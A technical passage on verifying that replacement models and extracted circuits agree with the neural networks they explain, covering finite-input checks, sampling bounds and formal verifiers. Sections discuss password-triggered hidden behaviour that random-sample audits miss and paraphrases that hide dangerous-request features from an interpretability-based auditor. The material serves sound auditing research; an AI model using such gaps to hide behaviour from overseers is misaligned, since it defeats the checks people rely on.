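If the inputs form a finite list, the checker can run both models on every entry. If the models always agree, the claim holds for the whole list and the researcher needs no statistics. But the result doesn't extend to any other prompt, even one that differs only by a comma.

Lists of inputs work best when they cover an entire task. Ameisen and colleagues recorded what each feature does across the full range of addition problems they studied, and this exposed mistakes in their labels. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because they had gone by what came after it in examples of ordinary text. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

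Most language tasks are too open-ended to check every possible input, so the researcher has to list the inputs on which the two models must agree. Somani wrote such a list for a task in which a model closes a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The check compares only the logits for those two marks and treats the mark with the higher logit as the model's decision. It applies to a circuit, the part of the network that remains when the researcher keeps some connections and sets the contributions of the rest to zero.

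In direct verification, one of Somani's three settings, the solver works on the circuit itself. This succeeded for a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. With that vocabulary, the quote task has only 128 possible inputs, as does a similar task with square and curly brackets.

Surrogate-mediated verification uses a small ReLU network to imitate a circuit that is too hard for the solver. The solver then compares a readable program with the imitation. One program for the quote task matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-character counterexample, `!"!`. The program output a double quotation mark to close the quotation, while the imitation and the circuit both output a single one. The program's answer looks correct, but it doesn't match what the circuit does.

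In the third setting, verified distillation, a readable program replaces part of the attention mechanism, and the proof covers the altered model.

### A circuit checked on 1,280 prompts

Somani applied verified distillation to a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The model used simpler attention and MLP functions than GPT-2, and further training removed its normalisation steps while raising its prediction loss by only 0.0087. These changes make the network easier to express in a form a solver can handle.

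Somani originally planned to find small circuits that already did the two tasks. A pilot list of 128 prompts turned out to contain only 16 different ones, each repeated eight times. Three further rounds used distinct prompts. In each, Somani chose the circuits using prompts from earlier rounds or prompts set aside for that purpose, then tested them once on new prompts.

| Round | Prompts used to choose the circuits | New prompts | Passed by the quote circuit | Passed by the bracket circuit |
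|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit kept all 144 heads, which makes its perfect score in round C less impressive. Small circuits repeatedly came close to exact agreement on new prompts, but Somani never found one that was exact for both tasks.

He then set out to build a circuit instead of finding one, for the quote task only. The domain became the 1,280 prompts of round C, half for each kind of quote mark. For two heads in the quote circuit, a search produced short programs that compute where the heads attend using only token identities and positions. The heads kept their learned matrices for reading information from the positions they attend to and writing it to the residual stream.

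After the whole model was retrained around the programs, it gave the right answers, but it made the same decisions when Somani removed the program heads. This happened because other parts of the network could also do the task. In an audit before any programs went in, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both heads set to zero.

He solved this by freezing every parameter outside the program heads and training only the heads' reading and writing matrices. Removing the heads then removes everything this training changed, so the training cannot have created a new path that bypasses them. The final circuit has three connections, from the embeddings to the first MLP, from there to a single program head, and from that head to the logits.

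The verifier proved that this circuit makes the same decision as a symbolic reference program on all 1,280 prompts. It also proved that changes to irrelevant content never affect the decision, and that deleting any one connection changes the decision on 640 prompts. The whole check, including a test of small continuous changes, took 66.6 seconds. For a given prompt, the program's choices and the sign of every input to the MLP's activation function are fixed, so the circuit reduces to exact fractions that the verifier can compare without searching.

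Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its decisions. The formal method adds the continuous test, exact arithmetic and a record that others can check.

The result also falls short of a verified replacement model. The circuit matches a program that gives the right quotation mark, but Somani doesn't claim that the original network's attention works this way. The original network also still has the other route. Understanding the circuit perfectly would therefore not be enough to understand how the full model closes quotations.

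### Continuous regions

Unlike a list of inputs, a proof over a region covers infinitely many points. Somani takes the final residual stream $r$ for each prompt and lets every entry change by up to ε. Without normalisation, the logit for token $t$ is $u_t^{\mathsf T} r + b_t$, where the vector $u_t$ and the number $b_t$ are fixed. Let $y$ be the mark the circuit chooses, $t$ the other mark, and $m$ the margin between their logits.

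Changing one entry of $r$ by ε changes the margin by at most ε times the difference between the corresponding entries of $u_y$ and $u_t$. In the worst case, every entry moves in the harmful direction, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon \|u_y - u_t\|_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute differences. The decision is therefore safe for every ε below

$$\rho = \frac{m}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}.$$

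For example, if the margin is 0.2 and $u_y - u_t = (3, -1)$, then $\rho = 0.2/4 = 0.05$. Lowering the first entry of $r$ by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 reduces the margin to zero. For the quote circuit, the smallest ρ across the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015 and the median was 0.023, so every prompt passed at ε = 0.01.

This test compares a circuit with itself, but the same formula can help compare two models. If a stand-in's final stream differs from the circuit's by less than 0.015 in every entry on one of these prompts, and both use the same $u$ and $b$, the stand-in must choose the same mark. This requirement is tight, since 0.015 is only 5% of the typical spread of the stream's entries near the full model's output, which was about 0.3.

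A proof over a region around the final residual stream doesn't cover how the attention and MLP layers respond to changes in their own inputs, because the changes it considers come after those layers. A region around the embeddings would cover those responses too.

A region of embedding space is an awkward way to describe a set of prompts. Replacing a word usually moves its embedding a long way, probably out of the region, so some verifiers build regions that contain the embeddings of a word's synonyms. Nearly all the points in a region correspond to no text, which leads to false mismatches, as a badly chosen cut point does.

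The verifier sometimes gives no definite answer. In one version of Somani's small model, the normalisation step used different linear formulas in different ranges. For half of the 128 inputs in each task, the region spanned more than one range and the verifier returned "unknown", although it found no case where the decision changed. A version with no normalisation passed.

### Samples from a distribution

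When a domain is too large to list, a researcher can draw prompts at random and count disagreements. If the two models disagree on a randomly drawn prompt with probability $p$, they agree on all $n$ independently drawn prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$.

Suppose they agree on all $n$. If $p$ were 0.1% or more, the probability of such a clean result would be at most $0.999^n$. For this to be no more than 5%,

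$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2.$$

If the two models agree on all of 2,995 prompts, their disagreement rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For other rates, the number of prompts needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

| Disagreement rate to rule out | Agreeing prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

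The main attraction of sampling is that the bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it works as well for a commercial language model as for a tiny one. The 95% means that if the true disagreement rate were 0.1%, at most one such test in 20 would find no disagreements by luck.

The bound also depends on how the researcher collects the prompts. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so 3,000 tokens from ten documents provide much less evidence than 3,000 tokens from 3,000 documents. The researcher also can't adjust the replacement after a failure and retest it on the same prompts, since it may pass only because it was adjusted to fit them. Somani's rule of testing on each new set only once avoids this problem.

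His results show how modest the bound is for small samples. In round B, the quote circuit passed all 256 new prompts. If those prompts had been drawn at random, passing them all would have ruled out a failure rate above about 1.2%. The quote circuit chosen for round C then failed on one prompt in 512, or 0.2%.

### When someone chooses the input

Two models with a low disagreement rate can still differ completely on a particular prompt. Suppose the original network has a hidden behaviour that only a certain password triggers, and the replacement lacks it. Someone who knows the password can trigger the behaviour every time, but if the password appears in one prompt in a trillion, a sample of 2,995 prompts has about three chances in a billion of including it. The flawed replacement will therefore pass the test almost exactly as often as a perfect one, so a pass is almost no evidence that the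 replacement has the hidden behaviour.

The same problem arises in milder form whenever the model's users differ from the sample. Let $P$ be the distribution the researcher sampled and $Q$ the distribution of prompts in use. If no prompt is more than $c$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

$$\text{disagreement rate under } Q \le c \times \text{disagreement rate under } P.$$

With $c = 10$, a rate of 0.1% in the sample allows up to 1% in use. For an attacker who always types the password, $c$ is a trillion, so the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out.

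Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't draw prompts from $P$. Researchers can instead search for prompts on which the models disagree, as attackers would. Searching can refute a claim of agreement much faster than random sampling can. But if a search finds no disagreement, there is no formula like the one above to measure how strongly that supports the claim, since the next attacker may search differently.

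### Two agreement scores that don't compare

The choice of prompts can change an agreement score a lot, even when nobody chooses them adversarially. The score is an average over kinds of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is. If a replacement agreed with the original on 50% of hard tokens and 95% of easy ones, it would score 81.5% on text where 30% of the tokens are hard, and 50% on a test with only hard tokens.

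Ameisen and colleagues report 50% agreement for their largest CLT, measured on harder tokens, which the 18-layer model predicts correctly but with a confidence below 80%. They exclude the more confident cases as "boring". One test passage is a technical description that stops at "the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled". Another is a line of dialogue that stops at "Good", where the next word is "luck".

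The lack of easy tokens probably lowered the score. Excluding tokens that the original model predicted wrongly may have raised it, because a model that predicts the wrong token often gives several tokens similar probabilities, and a small error in the replacement model can then change which one ranks first. The score on all tokens of ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure, 98.7%, in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* They study agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, and how the model stores facts about a user (Write), updates them (Manage) and answers questions from them (Read). They replaced the MLPs of the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) with per-layer transcoders and compared the top tokens on 50 prompts for each operation. The figure is the average over the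 three operations and would correspond to 148 matches out of 150.

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 18-layer research model | Qwen3 0.6B, with 28 layers |
| Replacement | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
| Prompts | Short passages of varied text | Instructions for three memory operations |
| Next token | Almost any word | The first word of an answer in a set format |
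| Error terms | None | Not stated for this test |
| Same top token | 50% | 98.7% |

The memory prompts constrain the model's output much more than ordinary text does. For the Manage operation, the prompt ends just where the model must choose among "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" and "NONE". A replacement model can make sizeable errors and still pick the same word. The sample is also small. With two failures in 150 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 4%, even for prompts of exactly this kind.

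The error terms are a bigger difficulty. When Mao and colleagues build circuits, they add an error term for each prompt, as in a local replacement model. They don't say whether they also did so when they measured agreement. If they did, the two models should match except for rounding, however inaccurate the transcoders are.

The reported KL divergences suggest that the test may have included error terms, because they are about as large as rounding alone might cause. The average for this model was 0.0004, and the largest average for any of the four Qwen3 models was 0.0026. The models ran in bfloat16, where logits near 20 are 0.125 apart. Rounding to steps of that size produces errors with a variance of $0.125^2/12$, or about 0.0013, and the resulting KL divergence is roughly half of that, 0.0007. This evidence isn't conclusive, because KL divergence is also very small when both models are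 nearly certain of the same token, as they may be on prompts like these.

This uncertainty affects one of the paper's conclusions. Mao and colleagues found no detectable circuits for Write or Read in the smallest model, and they use the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. This argument is reasonable if the test had no error terms, since the prompts come from the operations in question, but the figure can't support the conclusion if the test included them. Repeating the test with the error terms switched off would settle the matter.

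The two results come from different networks, transcoders and prompts, and possibly different kinds of replacement model, so they don't show that the per-layer transcoders are almost twice as faithful as the CLT. A fair comparison would run both kinds of transcoder on the same network and prompts, with no error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 18-layer model, the CLT matched the original's top token more often than per-layer transcoders did.

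### All possible inputs

A chip designer usually wants the two designs to agree on every input, apart from any don't-cares. For a language model, that would mean every sequence of tokens up to its maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a limit of 1,024 tokens, there are more than $10^{4800}$ such sequences. No computer could check them one by one, so a proof would have to cover many sequences at once, as a SAT solver does with a multiplier's inputs.

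A pass on this domain would be valuable because researchers would not need to predict what users will type, and an attacker could not find a prompt that the check had missed.

For current transcoders, though, the claim is probably false as well as unproved. Researchers train transcoders on ordinary text, and nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, so there is little reason to expect small errors on them. An ε that covers every sequence must be at least as large as the worst error, and it could easily be too large to support any useful conclusion about the original network.

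A researcher could set a small tolerance ε for ordinary text and a weaker requirement for all other inputs. On those other inputs, the replacement might only have to predict correctly whether the original refuses a dangerous request. The claim would still cover all inputs, but it would require less precision where precision is hardest to achieve.

### Don't-cares and evasions

The alternative is to leave strange inputs out of the domain. This is legitimate for the decimal display circuit because the rest of the device never produces the excluded values. That reason doesn't depend on how well the revised circuit handles them.

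Language models sometimes come close to this. Suppose a company's software sends a model only the prompts on a fixed menu and users can't add any text. A researcher can then ignore every other prompt, as long as the software stays the same. The memory prompts of Mao and colleagues also have fixed instructions and a fixed answer format, but the prompt for the Write operation includes the user's conversation. That conversation could contain anything, so strange inputs can still reach the model.

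Excluding inputs because they are unlike the transcoder's training data is much harder to justify. The scrambled malware request for which Ameisen and colleagues got a graph full of error nodes is unlike most training text, but people do type such requests, and the original network refused this one. Calling this prompt a don't-care would mean excluding it because the replacement does badly on it, and an attacker could exploit the gap.

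Checking agreement on a limited domain is legitimate if the researcher states the limit whenever he states the result. Somani used the 1,280 prompts to build and adjust the circuit as well as to verify it, so passing the check is no evidence that the circuit works on other quotations. He acknowledges this, and he also published a counterexample from outside the domain, a synthetic input of no more than three tokens. It would be misleading to omit the restriction and describe the result as a verified account of how GPT-2 closes quotations.

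A limit on the inputs is more useful if software can detect prompts outside it. For example, the software could measure the error nodes on each new prompt and withhold the explanation when they are too large. The researcher could then report how often this happens on real traffic, and a person could review those cases. An attacker could still write prompts that trigger a review every time, but doing so would attract attention. The method would miss prompts where a small error node has a large effect, so it would need to be tested by people trying to find such prompts.

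### How wide a domain a claim needs

A replacement model can be useful without matching the original on every input. A researcher who wants to know why the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" needs the two models to agree on that prompt, and perhaps on some rewordings and other athletes. Their behaviour on computer code or scrambled text is irrelevant. The right domain for this question is a finite list of prompts, which the researcher can check in full.

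A random sample of real conversations is a good choice of inputs for testing a claim about typical behaviour, such as how a model usually updates its memory of a user. Such a claim can be true despite rare exceptions, and the sampling bound measures how rare they are.

A safety audit often makes a stronger claim, for example that a model will never help anyone write malware. A single prompt is enough to refute this claim, and attackers will look for one, so the domain has to include whatever they can type. Suppose an auditor finds no malware-writing circuit in a replacement model that agreed with the original on 2,995 random conversations. That would be decent evidence about how the original behaves with ordinary users. To cover attackers' prompts, the auditor would need a limit on the difference between the two models that holds even for inputs nobody has sampled.

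## Bounding the difference between two networks with a solver

The neural counterpart of a miter feeds one input to two networks and subtracts their outputs. If $f$ is the original network and $g$ the stand-in, the combined network computes

$$d(x) = f(x) - g(x).$$

Two networks are ε-equivalent on a domain $D$ if no entry of the difference between their outputs, $d(x)$, exceeds ε in absolute value for any $x$ in $D$. Subtraction is a linear layer, so the two networks and the subtraction together form a single neural network. Researchers can give this network to a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs.

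Computing the largest difference exactly is usually too hard, so researchers compute a lower and an upper limit on it. A search for bad inputs gives the lower limit, because the largest difference is at least as big as any the search finds. A verifier gives the upper limit, which holds for every input in $D$. If a search finds a difference of 0.3 and a verifier proves that no difference exceeds 0.5, the true maximum is between 0.3 and 0.5. When the two limits are far apart, the search may have missed the worst input, or the verifier's approximations may be too loose.

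### Why separate bounds are too loose

Suppose two networks have one neuron each, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $g(x) = \text{ReLU}(1.1x - 0.05)$, and $x$ is between 0 and 1. Below $x = 0.05/1.1$, or about 0.045, $g(x)$ is 0, so the difference $f(x) - g(x)$ is $x$. Above that point, the difference is $x - (1.1x - 0.05) = 0.05 - 0.1x$, which falls from about 0.045 to −0.05. The exact range of the difference is therefore about $[-0.05, 0.045]$.

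The simplest verifier bounds each network separately. It finds that $f$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $g$ in $[0, 1.05]$, so $f - g$ lies in $[-1.05, 1]$. This bound is correct but about 20 times too wide. The bound allows for $f$ receiving $x = 0$ while $g$ receives $x = 1$, which can't happen because they share an input.

A zonotope keeps track of the shared input. It is a set of vectors of the form

$$c + \beta_1 g_1 + \cdots + \beta_p g_p, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1,$$

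where $c$ is the centre and each $g_i$ is a direction in which the set extends. Here $x = 0.5 + 0.5\beta$, and both networks depend on the same $\beta$. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly. A ReLU doesn't, so if its input $a$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the verifier encloses the output in a slanted band:

$$\lambda a \le \text{ReLU}(a) \le \lambda(a - l), \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}.$$

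For $g$, the input ranges from −0.05 to 1.05, and the band is $1.05x - 0.048 \le g(x) \le 1.05x$. On this domain, $f(x) = x$. Subtracting $g(x)$ from $f(x)$ gives a difference between $-0.05x$ and $0.048 - 0.05x$, so its range is $[-0.05, 0.048]$, which is almost exact.

The result is much worse if $x$ can range from −1 to 1. Either neuron may then be on or off, so each needs its own band, and the errors of the two bands add up. The computed range grows to about $[-0.55, 0.55]$, although the exact range hasn't changed.

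Bounding the difference directly avoids most of this. Before the ReLUs, the two neurons differ by $0.05 - 0.1x$, which lies between −0.05 and 0.15. ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers or reverses their order, so the difference between the neurons' outputs lies between zero and the original difference.

| Method | $x$ in $[0, 1]$ | $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | [−1.05, 1] | [−1.05, 1] |
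| Zonotopes with a shared input | [−0.05, 0.048] | [−0.55, 0.55] |
| Bound on the difference itself | [−0.05, 0.05] | [−0.05, 0.15] |
| Exact range | [−0.05, 0.045] | [−0.05, 0.045] |

### Exact methods and their limits

To find the exact range, a solver has to consider each ReLU both on and off. Mixed-integer programming does this with a variable $b$ that can only be 0 or 1. If $z$ is the ReLU's output, the constraints are

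$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge a, \quad z \le ub, \quad z \le a - l(1 - b).$$

Setting $b = 0$ forces $z$ to be 0, and setting $b = 1$ forces $z$ to equal $a$. The solver then maximizes $f(x) - g(x)$ subject to every neuron's constraints. In the example, both choices of $b$ give a maximum of about 0.045, at the point where $g$ switches on.

With $n$ undecided ReLUs, there are up to $2^n$ combinations. Kleine Büning and colleagues used this encoding for equivalence checking, and Teuber and colleagues (2021) report that it worked well on small cases, including a pair of digit classifiers with 64 input pixels and 84 ReLUs in total.

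Their own method, geometric path enumeration, follows whole sets of inputs through the networks. When a ReLU is on for part of a set and off for the rest, it splits the set at the boundary between the two parts. After passing a piece through the first network, it sends the same inputs through the second and splits again where necessary. Both networks are linear on each final piece, so the largest difference between their outputs is easy to find. In the example, $[0, 1]$ splits into two pieces at 0.045.

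The number of pieces can also grow exponentially. Teuber and colleagues reduced it by using approximate zonotopes and splitting them only where they were too loose. This cut the total time for nine pairs of networks from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. On the four pairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, their method took between 85 and 327 seconds per pair, while the mixed-integer method hit a three-hour limit on three of the pairs. But the mixed-integer method was faster on four of the five pairs of digit classifiers.

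No method is likely to be fast on every pair of networks. The 2021 paper proved that checking ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved the same for top-1 equivalence. A counterexample can be confirmed quickly, but proving that none exists is as hard as any problem in coNP, including checking that two digital circuits are equivalent.

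Deciding whether any input makes a network's output satisfy certain linear conditions is known to be hard. To show that checking ε-equivalence is hard too, Teuber and colleagues build a second network that contains the first plus an encoding of those conditions. The two networks differ by at least ε on some input exactly when the conditions can be met, so a fast equivalence checker would solve the original problem quickly.

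These results concern the worst case. As with circuits, a verifier can do much better when the two designs resemble each other.

### Tracking the difference from layer to layer

Differential verification bounds the gap between two networks at every layer, not only at the end. Paulsen and colleagues introduced it in two tools, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff. Suppose the activations entering a layer are $h_1$ in one network and $h_2$ in the other. After the layer's linear step, the difference is

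$$(W_1h_1 + b_1) - (W_2h_2 + b_2) = W_1(h_1 - h_2) + (W_1 - W_2)h_2 + (b_1 - b_2).$$

The term $W_1(h_1 - h_2)$ carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The rest comes from the layer's own weights and is zero if they are the same in both networks.

VeryDiff, a tool Teuber and colleagues presented in 2024, keeps a zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them. At each pair of ReLUs, it distinguishes nine cases, depending on whether each neuron is always on, always off or undecided. In the three cases where at least one neuron is undecided and the other isn't always off, it must add a new error term to the difference zonotope.

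The tests of VeryDiff used pruned networks, in which some neurons had been removed and the rest sometimes trained further. VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 collision-avoidance cases and 352 digit-classifier cases. The leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved it in 121 and 175 when run on the combined networks. Using the difference zonotope increased the number of proofs for digit classifiers about 15-fold. α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples for the digit classifiers.

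This approach needs the two networks to be similar. In the 2021 paper, ReluDiff was very fast when the only change was rounding the weights, which altered them by about 0.00009 on average. On retrained networks, where the average change was 0.48, it was much slower and ran out of time when ε was small.

The formula is a poor fit for transcoders because there is no natural way to pair their features with the original neurons. An MLP in GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, while a typical transcoder for it has 24,576 features. The formula should be more useful for the parts that a replacement model shares with the original. At an attention head's output matrix, for example, $W_1 - W_2$ is zero, so only the difference from earlier layers remains.

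#### Proving that the top answer stays the same

Tracking the difference doesn't help prove top-1 equivalence, and in the 2024 tests it slowed the proofs. The original network may rank an answer first by a tiny margin, so if the difference zonotope allows that margin to shrink at all, it can't rule out a change in ranking.

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a relation that requires the same top answer only where the original's confidence is at least some threshold $c$. At that confidence, the top logit exceeds every other by at least

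$$\ln\frac{c}{1 - c}.$$

This calculation gave the margin of 0.62 for "basketball" at 65%. A bound on the difference between the networks is now useful because that difference has to overcome a known margin. On classifiers for particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved this relation in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. Some of these proofs cover very little, since for three networks both tools could prove agreement only where the original was at least 99.99999% confident.

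A confidence threshold would also suit language models. A proof with $c = 0.8$ would apply to the easy tokens that Ameisen and colleagues left out of their 50% agreement test.

### Circuits that must match over a region

Verifiers can also compare a network with a circuit taken from inside it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this for small image networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and check the two outputs together. They call this a siamese encoding, and it has the same structure as a miter.

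Their input guarantee covers small changes to an image. Let $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ be the circuit's output on input $z$ when everything outside the circuit has the fixed values α. For every $z$ in a region around the chosen images,

$$\|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f(z)\| \le \delta.$$

The patching guarantee instead keeps the image fixed and varies α, the values of the parts outside the circuit. These parts may take any values that some input in the region would produce. To check the guarantee, Hadad and colleagues run the full network on a second input and copy its non-circuit activations into the circuit's half of the comparison.

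The two guarantees treat the unexplained part of the network much as the $|x|$ example treated error nodes. The input guarantee replaces that part with a constant, while the patching guarantee has to hold for a whole set of values. In hardware terms, the patching guarantee is closer to validity, which means that a design with a black box works whatever the box contains, but the patching guarantee covers only values the network can produce.

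To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the full network and removes one part at a time. It makes a removal permanent only if the verifier proves that the circuit still agrees with the network across the region. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same algorithm with the usual test, which checks agreement only on the images themselves. They then used the verifier to check whether those circuits also satisfied the input guarantee.

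| Task | Parts in the network | Circuit size, tested on images | Share that also hold across the region | Circuit size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

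All of the proved circuits hold across the region because the algorithm only returns circuits that do. The failure rate of the other circuits is more informative, given that adding an average of one to three parts was enough to fix the problem. Also, only 33% to 63% of the circuits chosen with the outside parts set to zero or to their average values satisfied the patching guarantee, depending on the task and the method.

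These percentages exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time. For classifiers, the check covers only the logit of the correct class, so a circuit could keep that logit within δ of the network's and still rank another class first.

Hadad and colleagues also show that removing parts one at a time can leave a circuit that still contains unnecessary parts. In a toy network that computes $x_2$, one circuit XORs three parts, $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. Removing any single part gives the wrong answer, but the two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so removing both is harmless. The researchers prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a circuit never breaks its agreement with the network. Requiring both guarantees at once ensures this property, provided that the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of reachable activations is itself reachable.

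The largest of these networks has 72 parts to choose from, while a language model has thousands of neurons in every layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) make the problem manageable by checking one layer at a time.

### Paraphrases and the features they change

Ladner and Althoff studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open models with between 124 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and chose a word with several meanings in each. Then they paraphrased the words before that one in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word with one, or having a language model rewrite the sentence.

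For each sentence and layer, they ran the paraphrases through the model and recorded the activations at the chosen word. They then defined a box in which each coordinate ranged from its lowest recorded value to its highest, and searched it for the point that changed the 20 most active features the most.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of features. It is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 20 features share 13, the index is 13/27, or about 0.48. The table gives the average index across layers.

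| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

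The main example uses the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." For this sentence, four of the eight most active features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B concern biology, such as cell processes and mould growth. The permitted changes include replacing "someone" with "somebody". A search aimed at those four features removed all of them from the top eight. An auditor who relied on the features to spot dangerous requests might then miss the altered request.

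However, the altered activation came from inside the box, and Ladner and Althoff don't give a sentence that produces it. Suppose two paraphrases have the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box around them also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), which neither paraphrase produces. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 coordinates, so a box can have $2^{768}$ corners, nearly all of them far from any recorded activation. The overlaps in the table are therefore for points in boxes around real paraphrases, and the paraphrases themselves may change the features much less. Someone trying to fool an auditor can choose the text but can't set the activations directly.

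A box can also be too small. It contains the activations that Ladner and Althoff recorded, but a combination of synonyms they didn't run could produce an activation outside it.

### Certifying a transcoder against its MLP

Having drawn a box $B$ for a sentence and a layer, Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder δ-equivalent to the MLP it imitates if

$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in B.$$

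The norm is the largest difference in any coordinate. An SAE has to reproduce its own input, so its condition is $\|h - \text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$.

This gives the bounded set that recorded error nodes lack. Each entry of the transcoder's error node must lie between −δ and δ for every activation in the box, including activations nobody has measured.

The difficulty is the transcoder's width. GPT-2's transcoder has 24,576 features, and a zonotope needs an extra direction for each undecided one. Written out in full, it could need a matrix with 24,576 rows and 25,344 columns, or about 623 million numbers. Ladner and Althoff avoid building this matrix by using the fact that a transcoder has only one nonlinear layer:

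1. Work out the range of each feature's input over the box. If coordinate $j$ can move by $r_j$ from the centre $h_0$, the input to feature $i$ can move by $\sum_j |w_{ij}|\,r_j$ from its value at $h_0$, where $w_{ij}$ is an entry of the encoder matrix.
2. Use this range to enclose the feature's output in a slanted band with slope $m_i$, as in the ReLU example.
3. Multiply the encoder, the slopes and the decoder together to get a single matrix, $M_{\text{TC}} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}(m)\,W_{\text{in}}$. For GPT-2, this has only 768 rows and 768 columns.
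4. Pass the box through the MLP layer by layer to get a similar matrix, $M_{\text{MLP}}$.
5. Subtract one from the other. For every $h$ in the box, the difference between the two outputs lies in $(M_{\text{MLP}} - M_{\text{TC}})h + I$, where $I$ is a box that collects the constants and the errors from all the bands.
6. Find the largest value this allows in any coordinate and compare it with δ.

If $d$ is the size of the residual stream and $n$ the number of features, the time grows with $d^2n$ instead of $dn^2$, and the memory with $dn$ instead of $n^2$. For GPT-2, this reduces both by a factor of about 32. Ladner and Althoff repeated the check with larger and smaller values of δ to find the smallest value they could prove. The search took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

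Step 5 lets the two networks' similar responses to the input cancel, as $x$ and $1.05x$ almost did in the one-neuron example. But the method doesn't pair neurons with features, so it has to add the two sets of errors from the bands instead of cancelling them, and the proved limit can be loose even for a good transcoder.

#### The gap between attack and proof

Ladner and Althoff proved a median bound δ below 1 for GPT-2's SAE at layer 1. They note that GPT-2's own residual stream varied by about this much on the same inputs, so the SAE's error could be as large as the effect of the paraphrase.

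Later layers gave worse results, in some cases too poor, in their view, to interpret meaningfully. The errors their search found also rose with depth, so loose proofs can't fully explain the trend. Part of the rise may come from scale. They measure δ in absolute units, so where the residual stream grows with depth, the same relative error gives a larger δ. The gaps were generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs, presumably because imitating an MLP is harder than copying an input.

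The type of feature also affects how tight the proofs are. A JumpReLU feature can jump from zero to its threshold, and its band has to include the whole jump. The gaps between search and proof were wider for the two Gemma models' SAEs, which use JumpReLU, than for GPT-2's transcoder, which uses ReLU.

The SAE for Llama 3.2 1B uses TopK to keep only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. Whether a feature is kept depends on all the others, so the verifier has to sort the features into those always kept, those never kept, and those it can't place in either group.

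| Paraphrase | Undecided features | Median error found by search | Median limit proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Full rewrite | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

In layer 1, the proved limit is about four times the error that search finds for one synonym, and about ten times the error it finds for a full rewrite, where almost every feature is undecided.

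### Training for a tighter bound

Since standard training rewards accuracy only on ordinary activations, Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's SAE at layer 6 in two other ways. Adversarial training searches for bad activations and adds them to the training data. Verification-aware training passes a whole box of activations through the SAE at each step and penalises the size of the resulting set of errors. They trained on 600 sentences and tested on another 200.

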